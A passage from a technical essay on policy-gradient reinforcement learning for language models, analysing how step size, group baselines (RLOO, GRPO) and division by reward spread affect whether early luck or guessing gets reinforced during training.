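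In Baudry and colleagues' example of what goes wrong above the threshold, bad luck turns the policy away from the better action, whereas the usual fear is that good luck reinforces a worse one. The better action is a gamble that pays +1 or −1 with a mean slightly above zero, and the safe action always pays 0. Suppose the gamble wins 55% of the time, the policy starts at even odds, and the step size is 0.5. If the first five gambles all lose, the policy's probability of gambling falls to 2.5%. From then on it gambles about once in forty attempts, and the safe action's reward of zero causes no update in between. With a step size of 0.05, the same five losses would lower the probability only to 43%. The proof covers this kind of failure, in which unlucky losses turn the policy away from a good gamble. Baudry and colleagues expect a similar result when the worse action also has a random reward,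 provided that it is lucky for long enough.

A simulation of that case used two actions, one winning 55% of the time and the other 50%. The table gives the percentage of 10,000 runs that lost more reward than choosing at random would have.

| Step size | After 5,000 attempts | After 10,000 | After 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.06% |
| 0.1 | 2.3% | 1% | 0.5% |
| 0.2 | 7.6% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
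| 0.5 | 19.9% | 17.6% | 15.5% |

The failures become rarer with time, as the limit theorem implies, but very slowly at the largest step size. Both actions have random rewards here, so the table shows how long the effects of bad luck last, but not whether they favour risky actions over safe ones.

A gamble that is only slightly worse than the safe action is the hardest to eliminate, because the safe step size shrinks with the gap between them. If the gamble's mean were 0.49 instead of 0.4, the step size would have to be below 0.01. Developers do not know the gap in advance. For two actions, Baudry and colleagues show that a step size chosen from the length of the run alone still makes the average loss per attempt shrink toward zero. This is less reassuring about how often the policy gambles, because a policy that settles on the 0.49 gamble loses only 0.01 per attempt and can therefore have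 a low average loss while gambling every time. Anyone who objects to gambling for reasons not reflected in the reward would need a stronger guarantee.

### When noise picks the winner

Early luck has a stronger effect when there are more actions. *A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (Lattimore, 2026) models training as a continuous process with random noise, which simplifies the mathematics. In the worst case under this model, the step size must be on the order of the squared gap, so a gap of 0.02 requires steps of around 0.0004 rather than 0.02.

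The hard case has two good actions with noisy rewards and almost equal means, plus many far worse actions. While the bad actions hold most of the probability, both good ones gain, and whichever is ahead gains faster. The same happens in Shang and colleagues' exact-average calculations, but here noise creates the lead. The process "picks a winner" at random, as Lattimore puts it, and that action holds nearly all the probability by the time the bad ones have disappeared.

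The squared gap comes from comparing the true difference's contribution to the lead, which is proportional to the gap, with the noise's contribution, which is proportional to the square root of the step size. If the rewards have a standard deviation of 1, then in Lattimore's approximation the better action's average lead, in standard deviations of the noise, is twice the gap divided by the square root of the step size. With a gap of 0.02 and a step size of 0.01, the average lead is 0.4 standard deviations, so the worse action comes out ahead in about a third of runs. If the two good actions were the only ones, the same step size would be small enough for logarithmic regret.

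Lattimore proves that regret on this problem grows in proportion to the length of the run when step sizes are above the order of the squared gap. A gamble slightly worse than an equally noisy alternative would therefore become the preferred action in a sizeable share of runs and remain so until training stopped. The proof requires the number of actions to grow with the logarithm of the run's length, and Lattimore believes that three actions would not be enough. An unlucky early stretch could eliminate a good gamble in the same way, so the result does not favour gambles as such.

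A companion paper, Lattimore (2026), in *A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits*, carries the positive half of the result over to ordinary training in discrete steps. For rewards between 0 and 1, it guarantees regret of order k · log(n) · log(k) divided by the step size, where k is the number of actions and n the number of attempts, if

step size ≤ (smallest gap)² / (120 · largest gap · log(nk))

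Suppose the running example also has a third action worth 0, so the gaps are 0.1 and 0.5. For 10,000 attempts, the formula requires a step size of about 0.000016. The regret bound is then almost two million before its constant factor, but a policy could lose at most 5,000 in that many attempts. The theorem is correct, but it gives no guarantee about the gamble in a run of that length. Lattimore calls the condition on the step size disappointing and suggests raising the step size during training once the better action has a secure lead, though it is hard to know when that has happened.

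An earlier paper, *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (2024), had also claimed logarithmic regret for step sizes on the order of the squared gap. Baudry and colleagues found a small flaw in its argument, and Lattimore thinks the corrected version probably gives a slightly weaker bound.

In *Convergence and Regret of the Policy Gradient for Multi-Armed Bandits in Diffusion Environment* (July 2026), Jia and Ouyang appear to relax the condition a great deal. They prove logarithmic regret for step sizes proportional to the gap itself divided by the number of actions. Their discrete-time version also covers any baseline that does not depend on the current action or its reward. When rewards and the baseline lie between 0 and 1, it is enough for the step size to be at most the smallest gap divided by twice the number of actions.

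For the example with three actions, that allows a step size of 0.0167, a thousand times the limit from Lattimore's formula. With this step size, the bound on regret over a million attempts is about 8,350 points. A run that gambled throughout would lose about 100,000 points, so at most about 8% of runs could gamble throughout.

This does not contradict Lattimore's lower bound, because the constant in Jia and Ouyang's result grows exponentially with the number of actions. With ten actions, one of them 0.02 below the best and the others 1 below it, their bound contains a term of more than ten trillion. The bound still grows logarithmically with the length of the run, but no run is long enough for that to matter. Jia and Ouyang also prove that the continuous process reaches the best action at any constant step size, again assuming no ties. They warn that this does not imply low average regret,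 because a few very bad runs can dominate the average.

These thresholds don't apply directly to a language model, because its outputs share parameters, whereas each action in a bandit has its own logit, and because one update usually combines many rollouts. But the thresholds rest on a more general comparison between the size of a step and the difference in mean reward. Early luck does lasting damage when a step moves the policy too far relative to that difference, so smaller differences require smaller steps.

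### Noise in a policy that gambles and in one that does not

The bandit results mostly treat all actions as equally noisy. But a gamble is noisier than a safe action, and a short calculation shows how this difference affects a single step.

Suppose that both have the same mean reward m and that the baseline is the policy's average reward, which is then also m. A safe action has an advantage of zero and changes nothing. The policy gambles with probability π, and a gamble with reward R changes the gamble's logit by α · (1 − π) · (R − m), where α is the step size. The average change is zero. Its variance is

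α² · σ² · π · (1 − π)²

where σ² is the variance of the gamble's reward. Jia and Ouyang's noise formula for two actions has the same form when only one action is random. When both are equally random it becomes symmetric, in proportion to π(1 − π).

| Probability of gambling | Variance of one step, in units of α²σ² |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0098 |
| 33% | 0.148 |
| 50% | 0.125 |
| 99% | 0.0001 |

The variance of the gradient estimate is 99 times larger for a policy that gambles 1% of the time than for one that gambles 99% of the time, so chance moves the second policy much less. If luck has already made a policy gamble almost always, further luck will take longer to bring it back.

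Unbiased training doesn't drift toward gambling, because the average change in the logit is zero at every value of π. The variance of a single step doesn't determine how many runs end up at either extreme.

The calculation is more reassuring when the gamble is slightly worse than the safe action. The correction is equally strong on average whether the policy gambles 1% or 99% of the time. But at 99%, the policy samples the gamble on nearly every attempt, so many tiny updates reduce its preference for the gamble slowly and fairly predictably. At 1%, most attempts change nothing, and then a single result moves the logit by almost the full step. A policy that wrongly avoids a good gamble therefore recovers only when it happens to gamble again and does well.

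### The hot stove effect

Psychologists and organization theorists know this second problem from learners that are not neural networks. Jerker Denrell and James March described it in *Adaptation as Information Restriction: The Hot Stove Effect* (2001). The name comes from Mark Twain's cat, which sits on a hot stove lid once and then avoids cold ones as well. A learner that repeats what went well and avoids what went badly will correct an impression that is too favourable, because it keeps trying the action, but not one that is too unfavourable. It therefore becomes biased against risky and unfamiliar options, even if it has no dislike of risk.

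Suppose a simple learner can choose between a sure reward of 0.5 and a gamble that gives 1 or 0 with equal probability, so both options have the same mean. It tries the gamble once and keeps gambling as long as its average reward from gambling is at least 0.5. Half of such learners stop after the first try. Only 25% are still gambling after ten tries and 8% after a hundred, and eventually all of them stop. The bias against the gamble would disappear if the learner could also see what the gamble would have given when it played safe.

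Learners can instead come to prefer the gamble when its losses are rare and large. Suppose the gamble pays 0.6 nine times in ten and −0.4 otherwise, which again averages 0.5. After five tries, 59% of learners have seen no loss and still prefer the gamble, compared with 31% for the even gamble. March's simulations of adaptive learners, published in 1996, had already produced both cautious and risk-seeking behaviour. Denrell's *Adaptive Learning and Risk Taking* (2007) gives the formal theory, in which a risk-neutral learner may come to prefer a sure thing to a symmetric gamble with the same mean, even if it learns optimally, and may come to prefer the gamble when the large deviations are losses.

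People do not always behave like these learners. *Learning, Risk Attitude and Hot Stoves in Restless Bandit Problems* (Guido Biele, Ido Erev and Eyal Ert, 2009) reports two experiments in which the chances of a good payoff changed over time. The typical participant did not become risk-averse. Participants repeated a risky choice more often after a win than after a loss, as the theory assumes, but they were still more likely to take the risk after losing a gamble than after playing safe. A learner that persists in this way keeps collecting information about the gamble, which weakens the hot stove effect. The experiments do not refute the effect for stable problems, because a changing environment gives learners more reason to try again.

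Only part of this carries over to policy gradients. REINFORCE stores a probability of gambling rather than a judgment of the gamble that could stay fixed. That probability never reaches zero, and when the policy does gamble again, the update is nearly full size. *Small steps no more* implies that the probability of a good gamble will eventually recover, whereas the simple learner never goes back to it. Within a run of limited length, though, the pattern is much the same. In Baudry and colleagues' hard case, early losses make the policy avoid a good gamble, so it misses the wins that would correct the mistake. Denrell and March found that slower adaptation makes learners more willing to take risks, and smaller policy-gradient steps similarly keep a few early losses from making the policy avoid a gamble.

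Lopsided gambles also make the typical run differ from the average over all runs. A gamble that usually wins a little and occasionally loses a lot looks better than it is until the first large loss, so most short runs will choose it too often. A long shot looks worse than it is until its first pass. If it passes one time in twenty, 60% of runs that try it ten times see no pass at all, and with a baseline above zero, each of those failures makes the next try less likely. The worry about lucky successes concerns the other 40%, where an early pass can raise the long shot's probability far above what its mean reward justifies. Unbiasedness balances the two groups in the average update, but a developer who trains one model will get a run from only one of them.

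## Small groups of rollouts per prompt

Language-model training usually estimates its baseline from a small group of rollouts per prompt. *CoRPO* (Garg, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the typical group size as 4 to 16. In a group that small, a gamble can easily win more often than its odds suggest, and its lucky wins also raise the average reward used as the baseline. Neither effect changes the direction of the average update, at least before any division by the spread of the group's rewards. But the rollouts for a single prompt rarely include enough losses to offset a run of lucky wins, so most of the cancellation must happen across prompts.

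### Comparing rollouts with one another

RLOO is unbiased because the rollouts are independent samples, so each rollout's baseline, the average reward of the others, does not depend on that rollout. The textbook *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) gives a short proof.

A simpler rule subtracts the average of the whole group. The shrinkage that Sakib calculated for this rule arises because a rollout's own reward makes up 1/G of that average:

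reward − group average = (G − 1)/G · (reward − average of the others)

*Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (Han and Hu, 2026) points out that the two rules differ only by this constant, which developers can absorb into the step size. For G = 8 the constant is 7/8, and it shrinks the credit for a lucky win and the penalty for a loss by the same proportion. *Dr. Kernel* (2026), which is about training models to write code for graphics processors, derives the same factor for each turn of a multi-turn task. The factor would matter only if groups differed in size, because a group of two would then get half its proper weight and a group of sixteen would get 15/16. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons, calls the difference between RLOO and GRPO modest at reasonable group sizes.

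Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization*, show that the update is a U-statistic, which here means an average over all pairs of rollouts in the group. For rollouts i and j, the quantity averaged is

½ · (R_i − R_j) · (∇ log π_i − ∇ log π_j)

A group of eight rollouts contains 28 pairs, and even a single pair gives an unbiased estimate of the policy gradient. A small group therefore makes the estimate noisier but does not bias it. Zhou and colleagues prove that, as groups grow, the estimate becomes as accurate as one that uses the policy's true average reward as its baseline.

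### Groups in which every rollout fails

Suppose a model passes a prompt 1% of the time and G is 8. About 92% of groups contain no pass. In those groups, every reward equals the group's average, so every advantage is zero and the prompt produces no update. About 7.5% of groups contain exactly one pass, which gets an advantage of +7/8, while each of the seven failures gets −1/8.

RLOO keeps the average penalty for failing the same but concentrates it in fewer groups. Most failures therefore get an advantage of zero while nearly every success gets a large one, which looks like the asymmetry that critics fear. With the true success rate of 0.01 as the baseline, every failure would get an advantage of −0.01. Under RLOO, a failure gets zero when the other seven rollouts also fail, which happens 93.2% of the time, and about −0.147 on average when at least one succeeds. The average over all failures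 is again −0.01.

The signal is scarce, though. Suppose half of the model's attempts work through the problem and pass 1.5% of the time, while the other half are guesses that pass 0.5% of the time. On average, only about one group in 13 produces an update, and roughly a quarter of those updates reinforce guessing, because a lone pass comes from a guess one time in four.

### Counting only the mixed groups

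*Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analyses only groups with at least one pass and one failure. On hard prompts, the average reward in these groups is higher than the true success rate. Such a group of eight rollouts averages at least 1/8, even if the true success rate is 1%. Every advantage in the group is then too low.

Yang and colleagues calculate how often the estimated advantage falls below its true value in mixed groups of two to eight rollouts, assuming that success rates are spread evenly over the range in question. The probability is above 0.63 for prompts with a success rate under one half and above 0.78 for those with a rate under one quarter. The estimate is always too low when the rate is under one eighth. On easy prompts, estimates tend to be too high. Yang and colleagues conclude that correct answers to hard prompts get too little weight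 and that wrong answers to easy prompts are penalized too little.

The paper's title is stronger than its theorem. Yang and colleagues state that the estimate is unbiased over all groups, including the uniform ones. Their formulas also show where the shortfall for correct answers comes from. In a mixed group, a correct answer has an average advantage of

(G − 1)/G · (1 − p)/(1 − p^(G−1))

where 1 − p is the advantage it would get with an exact baseline. For G = 8 and p = 0.01, the formula gives 0.866 instead of 0.99, and practically the whole gap is the 7/8 that comes from including the rollout's own reward. With RLOO the gap disappears.

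Counting only mixed groups does not change the direction of a prompt's average update. Uniform groups contribute zero, so the average over mixed groups equals the average over all groups divided by the fraction of groups that are mixed.

The restriction can matter when the software discards uniform groups and samples replacements. *What Broke & Why* recommends this method, called dynamic sampling, when the share of uniform groups rises on a task that developers cannot make easier. If the replacements come from freshly drawn prompts, all prompts keep their relative weights and only the step size grows. But if the software kept sampling the same prompt until its results were mixed, a prompt with a 1% success rate would count about 13 times as much as it should, while a prompt with a success rate near 50% would keep roughly its normal weight.

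That could make training encourage a gamble it would otherwise discourage. Suppose a model gambles half the time on each of two prompts. On the easier one, the gamble passes 40% of the time and the safe approach 50%. On the harder one, the gamble passes 2% of the time and the safe approach never does. With equal weights, the gaps in pass rate of −0.10 and +0.02 discourage gambling overall. If the harder prompt gets 13 times the weight, its gap counts as +0.26, and training encourages gambling on both. This distortion favours whatever does relatively well on hard prompts, which is the gamble when the safe approach never passes.

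Yang and colleagues propose giving correct answers more weight on prompts that are hard for the current model. Adding this to GRPO raised a 4-billion-parameter model's average score on five mathematics tests from 46.5% to 48.7%. The gain suggests that extra weight on rare successes can improve accuracy, which could be true even if the original update was unbiased.

### When the group's average is too low

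In the running example, the policy is equally likely to choose a sure reward of 0.5 or a 40% chance of 1. The table shows the effect of each possible number of wins in a group of eight rollouts that happens to contain four of each action, with the group's average reward as the baseline.

| Winning gambles | Probability | Group average | Change in gamble's logit, per unit of step size |
|---|---|---|---|
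| 0 | 13.0% | 0.25 | −0.125 |
| 1 | 34.6% | 0.375 | −0.0625 |
| 2 | 34.6% | 0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 15.4% | 0.625 | +0.0625 |
| 4 | 2.6% | 0.75 | +0.125 |

About 18% of these groups push the policy toward the gamble, 35% have no effect and 48% push it away. The average change is −0.025, the same as with an exact baseline. Less even splits give weaker comparisons, so the average over all splits is 7/8 of that figure.

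Garg and colleagues object that the group's average is noisy. They argue that it falls below the policy's true average about half the time, which inflates every advantage in the group. To check, they sampled 128 rollouts on each of 80 tasks, treated the average of the 128 as the true average, and drew groups of eight from them. Nearly half of the groups had inflated advantages. They grant that the estimate is unbiased over all possible groups, since the other groups have advantages that are too low.

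In the running example, the inflation doesn't favour gambling. The policy's true average is 0.45, so advantages are inflated only in groups where at most one of the four gambles won. Lucky wins reduce their own credit by raising the baseline. When all four gambles win, the baseline rises to 0.75 and each win gets an advantage of 0.25 instead of 0.55. In an evenly split group, the baseline's error also doesn't change the balance between the two actions, because it adds the same amount to the advantage of each of the four gambles and four safe actions.

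Garg and colleagues make a better case about the course of training. They argue that inflated advantages make a policy settle too early, while advantages that are too low do less harm. This fits the committal behaviour that Chung and colleagues found with low baselines, but that behaviour does not specifically favour gambles.

They also object that with graded rewards, a failed answer can get a positive advantage because the rest of the group did even worse. In one early batch, 18% of rollouts were failures with positive advantages. This can't happen with pass-or-fail rewards, since no failure can score above the group's average. With graded rewards, a rule that raises average reward should reinforce the better failures, provided that the developer really prefers a −1 to a −2.

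CoRPO, the method that Garg and colleagues propose, stops the baseline from falling below a fixed threshold. This introduces a bias against gambles. For example, suppose each group has two rollouts, the threshold is 0.5, and the policy chooses between a safe action and a gamble with the same mean that pays 1 or 0 with equal probability. If both rollouts gamble and lose, each gets an advantage of −0.5. If both gamble and win, the baseline rises to 1 and each gets an advantage of 0. The other combinations balance out, so the gamble becomes less likely on average.

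In the CoRPO experiments, models learned to judge pairs of candidate solutions. With training on coding problems, CoRPO had a higher average accuracy than GRPO on mathematics (61.7% against 60.2%) but a lower one on coding (65.5% against 67.1%).

### Cancellation across prompts

An 18% chance of a misleading group matters more when training visits each prompt only a few times, as is often the case. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes training a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, for 10,400 steps, with 16 outputs sampled for each of 32 questions per step. This amounted to 1.6 passes through the data, so each question came up only once or twice. If half of the outputs were gambles like the one in the running example, then on 17% of questions more than half of the gambles would win after one visit, and on 14% after two. A question with a 1% success rate would have an 85% chance of producing no update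 in one visit and a 72% chance of producing none in two.

Good luck on some prompts therefore has to cancel against bad luck on others, which requires updates on one prompt to change behaviour on the rest. Suppose the tendency to gamble depends on parameters that all prompts share. A step with 32 prompts and four gambles per prompt contains 128 gambles, and the chance that more than half win is below 1%.

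At the other extreme, a model might learn separately for each prompt whether to gamble. After one visit to each prompt, with four gambles and four safe actions, the tendency to gamble would be stronger on 18% of prompts. It would be weaker on a larger share, and what the model learned from the lucky prompts would not carry over to new tasks. Cases in between are harder. If a habit of gambling applies only to a particular error message, and that message occurs in three training prompts, the model tries the gamble only twelve times. There is a 16% chance that more than half of those tries succeed.

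Correcting guesses depends on this sharing even more. When the luck is in the environment, repeated visits to one prompt eventually reveal a risky action's losses. But a guess that matches the answer is rewarded on every visit, so the losses from guessing appear only on other prompts. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) reports training models on a single example for 1,000 to 2,000 steps. Such a run would never penalize a guess that matched the answer.

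If cancellation happens across prompts, it might seem best to spread a fixed number of rollouts over as many prompts as possible. Gong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning*, give a formula for the trade-off. With B prompts and G rollouts for each, the mean squared error of the RLOO gradient is

c₁/B + c₂/(BG) + c₃/(BG(G − 1))

c₁ measures how much the true gradient differs between prompts, while c₂ and c₃ measure the noise from randomly sampling rollouts from the policy. On one large set of mathematics problems, Gong and colleagues estimated that c₃ was about 507 times c₁ and close to c₂, so nearly all the error came from the random sampling of rollouts for each prompt.

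For a fixed total number of rollouts, those estimates imply a best group size of about 24. Groups of eight would have an error about 6% above the minimum, groups of four 21% and groups of two 78%. The c₂ term depends only on the total number of rollouts, so moderately small groups add little error as long as the step contains many rollouts overall.

Gong and colleagues also trained an 8-billion-parameter model with several group sizes and averaged its accuracy over ten mathematics tests. Accuracy was 40.8% with groups of 4, 43.7% with 8, 44.2% with 16, 41.4% with 32 and 44.5% with 64. It was lowest with groups of 4 but did not rise steadily with group size, and these tests do not measure the model's tendency to gamble.

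*Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) provides the most direct evidence that luck cancels across prompts. Bereket and Leskovec trained a 4-billion-parameter model to forecast whether altering a given gene would strongly affect a certain cell trait. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the recorded result. An overconfident forecast is then a gamble. If the true chance of an effect is 60%, a forecast of 99% earns a higher reward than an honest forecast of 60% in 60% of cases, but its average reward is −1.85, compared with −0.67 for the honest forecast.

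Each question had a single recorded result, which stayed the same through 16 passes over the data. All four rollouts for a question were scored against that result, so overconfidence in the right direction raised the reward in every rollout and on every pass. Overconfidence could lower the reward only on other questions. Even so, models trained with RLOO or plain mean-centring gave well-calibrated forecasts for altered genes that were not in the training data, with a calibration error of about 0.04.

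Confidence may spread across questions unusually easily, because every question in the experiment asked for the same kind of forecast. Shi and colleagues found that models that learned to answer solvable problems also stopped refusing unsolvable ones, which suggests that other habits spread too. Neither experiment tested a habit that comes up in only a few training prompts, where luck has the fewest chances to cancel out.

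## Dividing by the group's spread when rewards are pass or fail

The unbiasedness proofs do not cover GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng note in *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (2025) that this step makes the update a biased estimate of the gradient of the success rate. With pass-or-fail rewards, the division changes the size of the average update on any one prompt but not its direction. It also changes how much each prompt counts, which matters when a model learns one habit from many prompts.

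### Large advantages for rare passes

Suppose k of the G rollouts pass. Their average reward is k/G and the standard deviation is √(k(G − k))/G. Subtracting the first and dividing by the second gives

advantage of a pass = √((G − k)/k)

advantage of a failure = −√(k/(G − k))

Uniform groups still produce no update. For G = 16, mixed groups look like this:

| Passes in 16 | Pass, mean-centred only | Pass, GRPO | Failure, GRPO |
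|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.94 | 3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | 0.06 | 0.26 | −3.87 |

Wang and colleagues object to GRPO because of this pattern. In a group of sixteen, a lone pass gets 3.87 times the advantage of a pass in a balanced group, even if it was a guess. On a four-choice question, a group with only one pass did worse than blind guessing would on average, but that pass still gets the largest possible advantage. They conclude that the formula steers the model toward guessing.

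Part of the pattern comes from subtracting the mean, which alone gives a lone pass 1.9 times the advantage of a pass in a balanced group. Dividing by the spread roughly doubles that ratio. The fifteen failures have a combined advantage of −3.87, so whether the objection holds depends on which behaviour produced those failures.

### Why guessing does not gain on a single prompt

On the hard prompt from earlier, half of the attempts work through the problem and pass 1.5% of the time, while the other half are guesses that pass 0.5% of the time. In groups of sixteen with exactly one pass, that pass is a guess a quarter of the time, so guesses receive an average of 0.25 × 3.87 = 0.97 of positive advantage per group. But they also make up slightly more than half of the failures, so they receive 1.95 of negative advantage. The net advantage is −0.98 for guessing and +0.98 for working through the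 problem, compared with −0.24 and +0.24 without the division. Dividing by the spread therefore quadruples both the credit for a lucky guess and the net push against guessing.

*Prompts Live on an Arc* (2026) shows that, for any given number of passes, the average mean-centred update is a positive multiple of the gradient of the success rate p. The group's standard deviation depends only on the number of passes, so dividing by it cannot change the average update's direction.

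The same conclusion follows from looking at one action. Suppose an action passes with probability q. The other rollouts in the group are independent of this one, so they fix one advantage for a pass and another for a failure without regard to q. Averaged over the other rollouts, the action's expected advantage is q times the first plus (1 − q) times the second, which is a straight line in q. The advantages in every group sum to zero, so a rollout drawn from the whole policy, which passes with probability p, has an expected advantage of zero. The line therefore crosses zero at q = p, and it slopes upward because a pass always gets more than a failure:

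expected advantage = w(p) · (q − p), with w(p) > 0

An action's expected advantage is w(q − p), where q is the action's pass rate, p is the policy's average pass rate and w is a positive weight. An action that passes less often than average therefore gets a negative expected advantage, however large the reward for its rare passes. With mean-centring alone, w is (G − 1)/G for every prompt, where G is the group size. Dividing by the group's standard deviation changes w to the expected value of that standard deviation divided by p(1 − p).

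This argument applies not just to GRPO's advantages but to any that sum to zero, depend only on the number of passes and rank a pass above a failure. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, prove more generally that if the weights depend only on the pass counts, the average update is some function of p times the gradient of p.

The result also applies to Wang and colleagues' proposed remedy, which gives every pass the same advantage and scales the failures to balance the group. A guess and a reasoned answer still get equal credit when both pass. The remedy changes the weight on each prompt to about 1/(1 − p) in large groups, which removes GRPO's extra emphasis on hard prompts. If the remedy reduces guessing in trained models, the cause must be this reweighting or how individual training runs unfold, because the average update on a single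 prompt already had the right sign.

The formula allows training to encourage guessing when a guess passes more often than the model's reasoning. If reasoning on a trick question passes 10% of the time and a blind guess passes 25%, the guess is above average and becomes more likely, with or without the division. The reward causes this, as it did when abstaining earned nothing.

The division does have a drawback on a single prompt, because it makes some samples count for more. It multiplies a lone pass's advantage by 4.1 and a balanced group's advantages by 2. Halving the step size would offset the factor of 2, but a lucky pass on a hard prompt would still move the model about twice as far as under mean-centring alone. Early luck does more lasting damage when steps are large, so the division can make a short run on hard prompts more erratic. The division enlarges the step just as much when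 the lucky pass came from a good approach.

### The objective becomes an arcsine

In a large group, the standard deviation settles at √(p(1 − p)), so the weight on a prompt becomes

w(p) = 1/√(p(1 − p))

This is the derivative of 2 arcsin √p. Davis and Recht, and Thrampoulidis and colleagues, therefore describe GRPO as raising the average of 2 arcsin √p over the prompts, whereas the plain rule raises the average of p. Both functions increase with p, so improvement on any given prompt raises both, but GRPO's weight on that improvement depends on p. One extra percentage point of success has a weight of 2 when p is 50% and 4.6 when p is 5% or 95%.

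Groups of practical size weaken this effect. On a prompt that the model almost never passes, the weight approaches √(G − 1) for group size G, because most groups contain no pass. That limit is 2.6 for groups of eight and 3.9 for groups of sixteen. The distortion therefore grows with group size, as GRPO follows the arcsine objective more closely and moves further from the average success rate.

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, estimated the effect on 215,608 mathematics problems, using an 8-billion-parameter model's success rates over 64 attempts at each. In the large-group limit, problems with success rates below 10% or above 90% supply 13.9% of the training signal without the division and 24.7% with it. In a simulated run with groups of eight, their share rose only from 14.3% to 17.0%.

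Bay and Yearick show that a group's whole update under GRPO equals its standard deviation times the difference between the average gradients of its passing and failing rollouts. In a group of eight, a seven-to-one split has a standard deviation of 0.33, against 0.5 for an even split, so its update is about two thirds as large for the same difference in gradients. Without dividing by the standard deviation, it would be 44% as large. *What Broke & Why* describes GRPO as putting the most emphasis on prompts that are almost decided and very little on contested ones. That is true of the weight on a percentage point of improvement, but it overstates the case for the update itself.

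### A losing gamble that training favours

Dividing by the group's spread can reverse whether training reinforces a gamble whose value differs between prompts, as can resampling each prompt until its group is mixed. Suppose a model sees two kinds of prompt equally often and cannot tell them apart when it decides whether to gamble. On hard prompts, the gamble passes 10% of the time and the safe way never passes. On middling prompts, the gamble passes 45% of the time and the safe way 60%. Always gambling therefore lowers the average pass rate to 27.5%, from 30% for a model that never gambles.

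If the policy gambles half the time, its success rate is 5% on hard prompts and 52.5% on middling ones. The gamble's success rate minus the safe way's is +0.10 on hard prompts and −0.15 on middling ones. Since the factor π(1 − π) is the same for both kinds of prompt, the average change in the gamble's logit has the same sign as the weighted sum of these two differences.

| Rule | Weight on hard prompts | Weight on middling prompts | Weighted sum |
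|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-centring, before the common factor (G − 1)/G | 1 | 1 | −0.050 |
| Division by the spread, G = 8 | 2.473 | 1.857 | −0.031 |
| Division by the spread, G = 16 | 3.267 | 1.936 | +0.036 |
| Division by the spread, very large G | 4.588 | 2.002 | +0.158 |

Training still discourages the gamble with groups of 8 but encourages it with groups of 16, and the switch happens between groups of 11 and 12. With groups of 16, the average update keeps raising the probability of gambling until the model gambles about 92% of the time, while mean-centring would drive that probability toward zero. More data would not help, because the average update itself favours gambling.

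Taken alone, each prompt still gets an update in the right direction, since gambling is better on the hard prompts and worse on the middling ones. Under either rule, a model that could tell the two kinds apart would learn to gamble only on the hard ones, and it would pass more often than a model with one habit for both. Davis and Recht point out more generally that a sufficiently flexible model has the same optimum under any increasing function of p, which is to pass every prompt with certainty. The distortion matters to the extent that prompts share parameters, and the cancellation of luck across prompts depends on that same sharing.

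The distortion can also work against gambles. If the safe way passed 10% of hard prompts and the gamble none, while the gamble did better on middling prompts, all the signs in the table would reverse, and groups of sixteen would suppress a gamble that raises average reward. Easy prompts also count against gambling. If the safe way always passes them and the gamble passes 90% of the time, the policy's success rate is 95%, which gets the same weight as 5%. Adding as many of these prompts as there are hard ones would cancel the hard prompts' contribution, leaving the middling prompts to push the policy away from the gamble.

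Still, long shots probably have the biggest advantage over careful work on prompts where careful work fails, so a training set with many hard prompts and few easy ones is more worrying. Some developers deliberately give easy prompts less weight. Thrampoulidis and colleagues analyse a variant that multiplies GRPO's update by the group's failure rate, which changes the large-group weight to √((1 − p)/p). The weight is then 4.4 at a success rate of 5% but only 0.23 at 95%, so easy prompts barely count against long shots.

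### Why extra weight on rare passes may help

A model that solves a problem once in a hundred attempts has few chances to learn from success, and the plain rule gives a one-point gain in pass rate on that problem no more weight than the same gain on a problem the model already solves half the time. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, presents GRPO's weights as a sensible response to this. When p is low, GRPO reinforces passes more strongly than it penalizes failures, and when p is high it does the reverse. Wang and colleagues agree for problems with open-ended answers, where a rare pass usually comes from rare good reasoning.

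Mroueh also proves that GRPO raises a model's success rate above that of the reference model it starts from. The proof considers a version without clipping, in which each round finds the best policy given a penalty of strength β for departing from the reference model. The odds of success after a round are the reference model's odds multiplied by

exp(1/(β√(p(1 − p))))

apart from a small constant that prevents division by zero. With β = 1, one round would take a success rate of 5% to 84%. The same derivation without the division multiplies the odds by exp(1/β), which would take it to 13%. So both rules improve the success rate, and the division makes the improvement much faster on hard prompts.

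This result is less informative about luck. Mroueh's solution multiplies the probability of every passing answer to a prompt by the same factor. If a quarter of the reference model's passing answers to a prompt were guesses, a quarter would still be guesses after training. The analysis also lets the policy change freely on each prompt, so it leaves out the shared habits that cause the problem in the example with two kinds of prompt.

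Bay and Yearick's simulation has the same limitation. They simulated 6,000 prompts, each with its own single parameter, for 150 training steps. The quarter of prompts that were hardest at the start reached an average success rate of 99% with GRPO and 88% without the division. Part of that gap may come from larger updates, since at G = 8 the division more than doubles the average update even on a prompt with a 50% success rate.

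*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues for going further than GRPO. Its starting point is that ordinary training of classifiers maximizes the logarithm of the probability of the correct answer, whose gradient is

∇ log p = (1/p) · ∇p

A problem with a 1% success rate then has a weight of 100. The method, MaxRL, approximates this weighting by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by that average instead of by the standard deviation. If only one attempt in sixteen passes, it gets an advantage of 15 and each failure gets −1. *SoftmaxGRPO* (2026) reaches a similar family of weights in a different way, with a setting that moves between the plain rule and 1/p.

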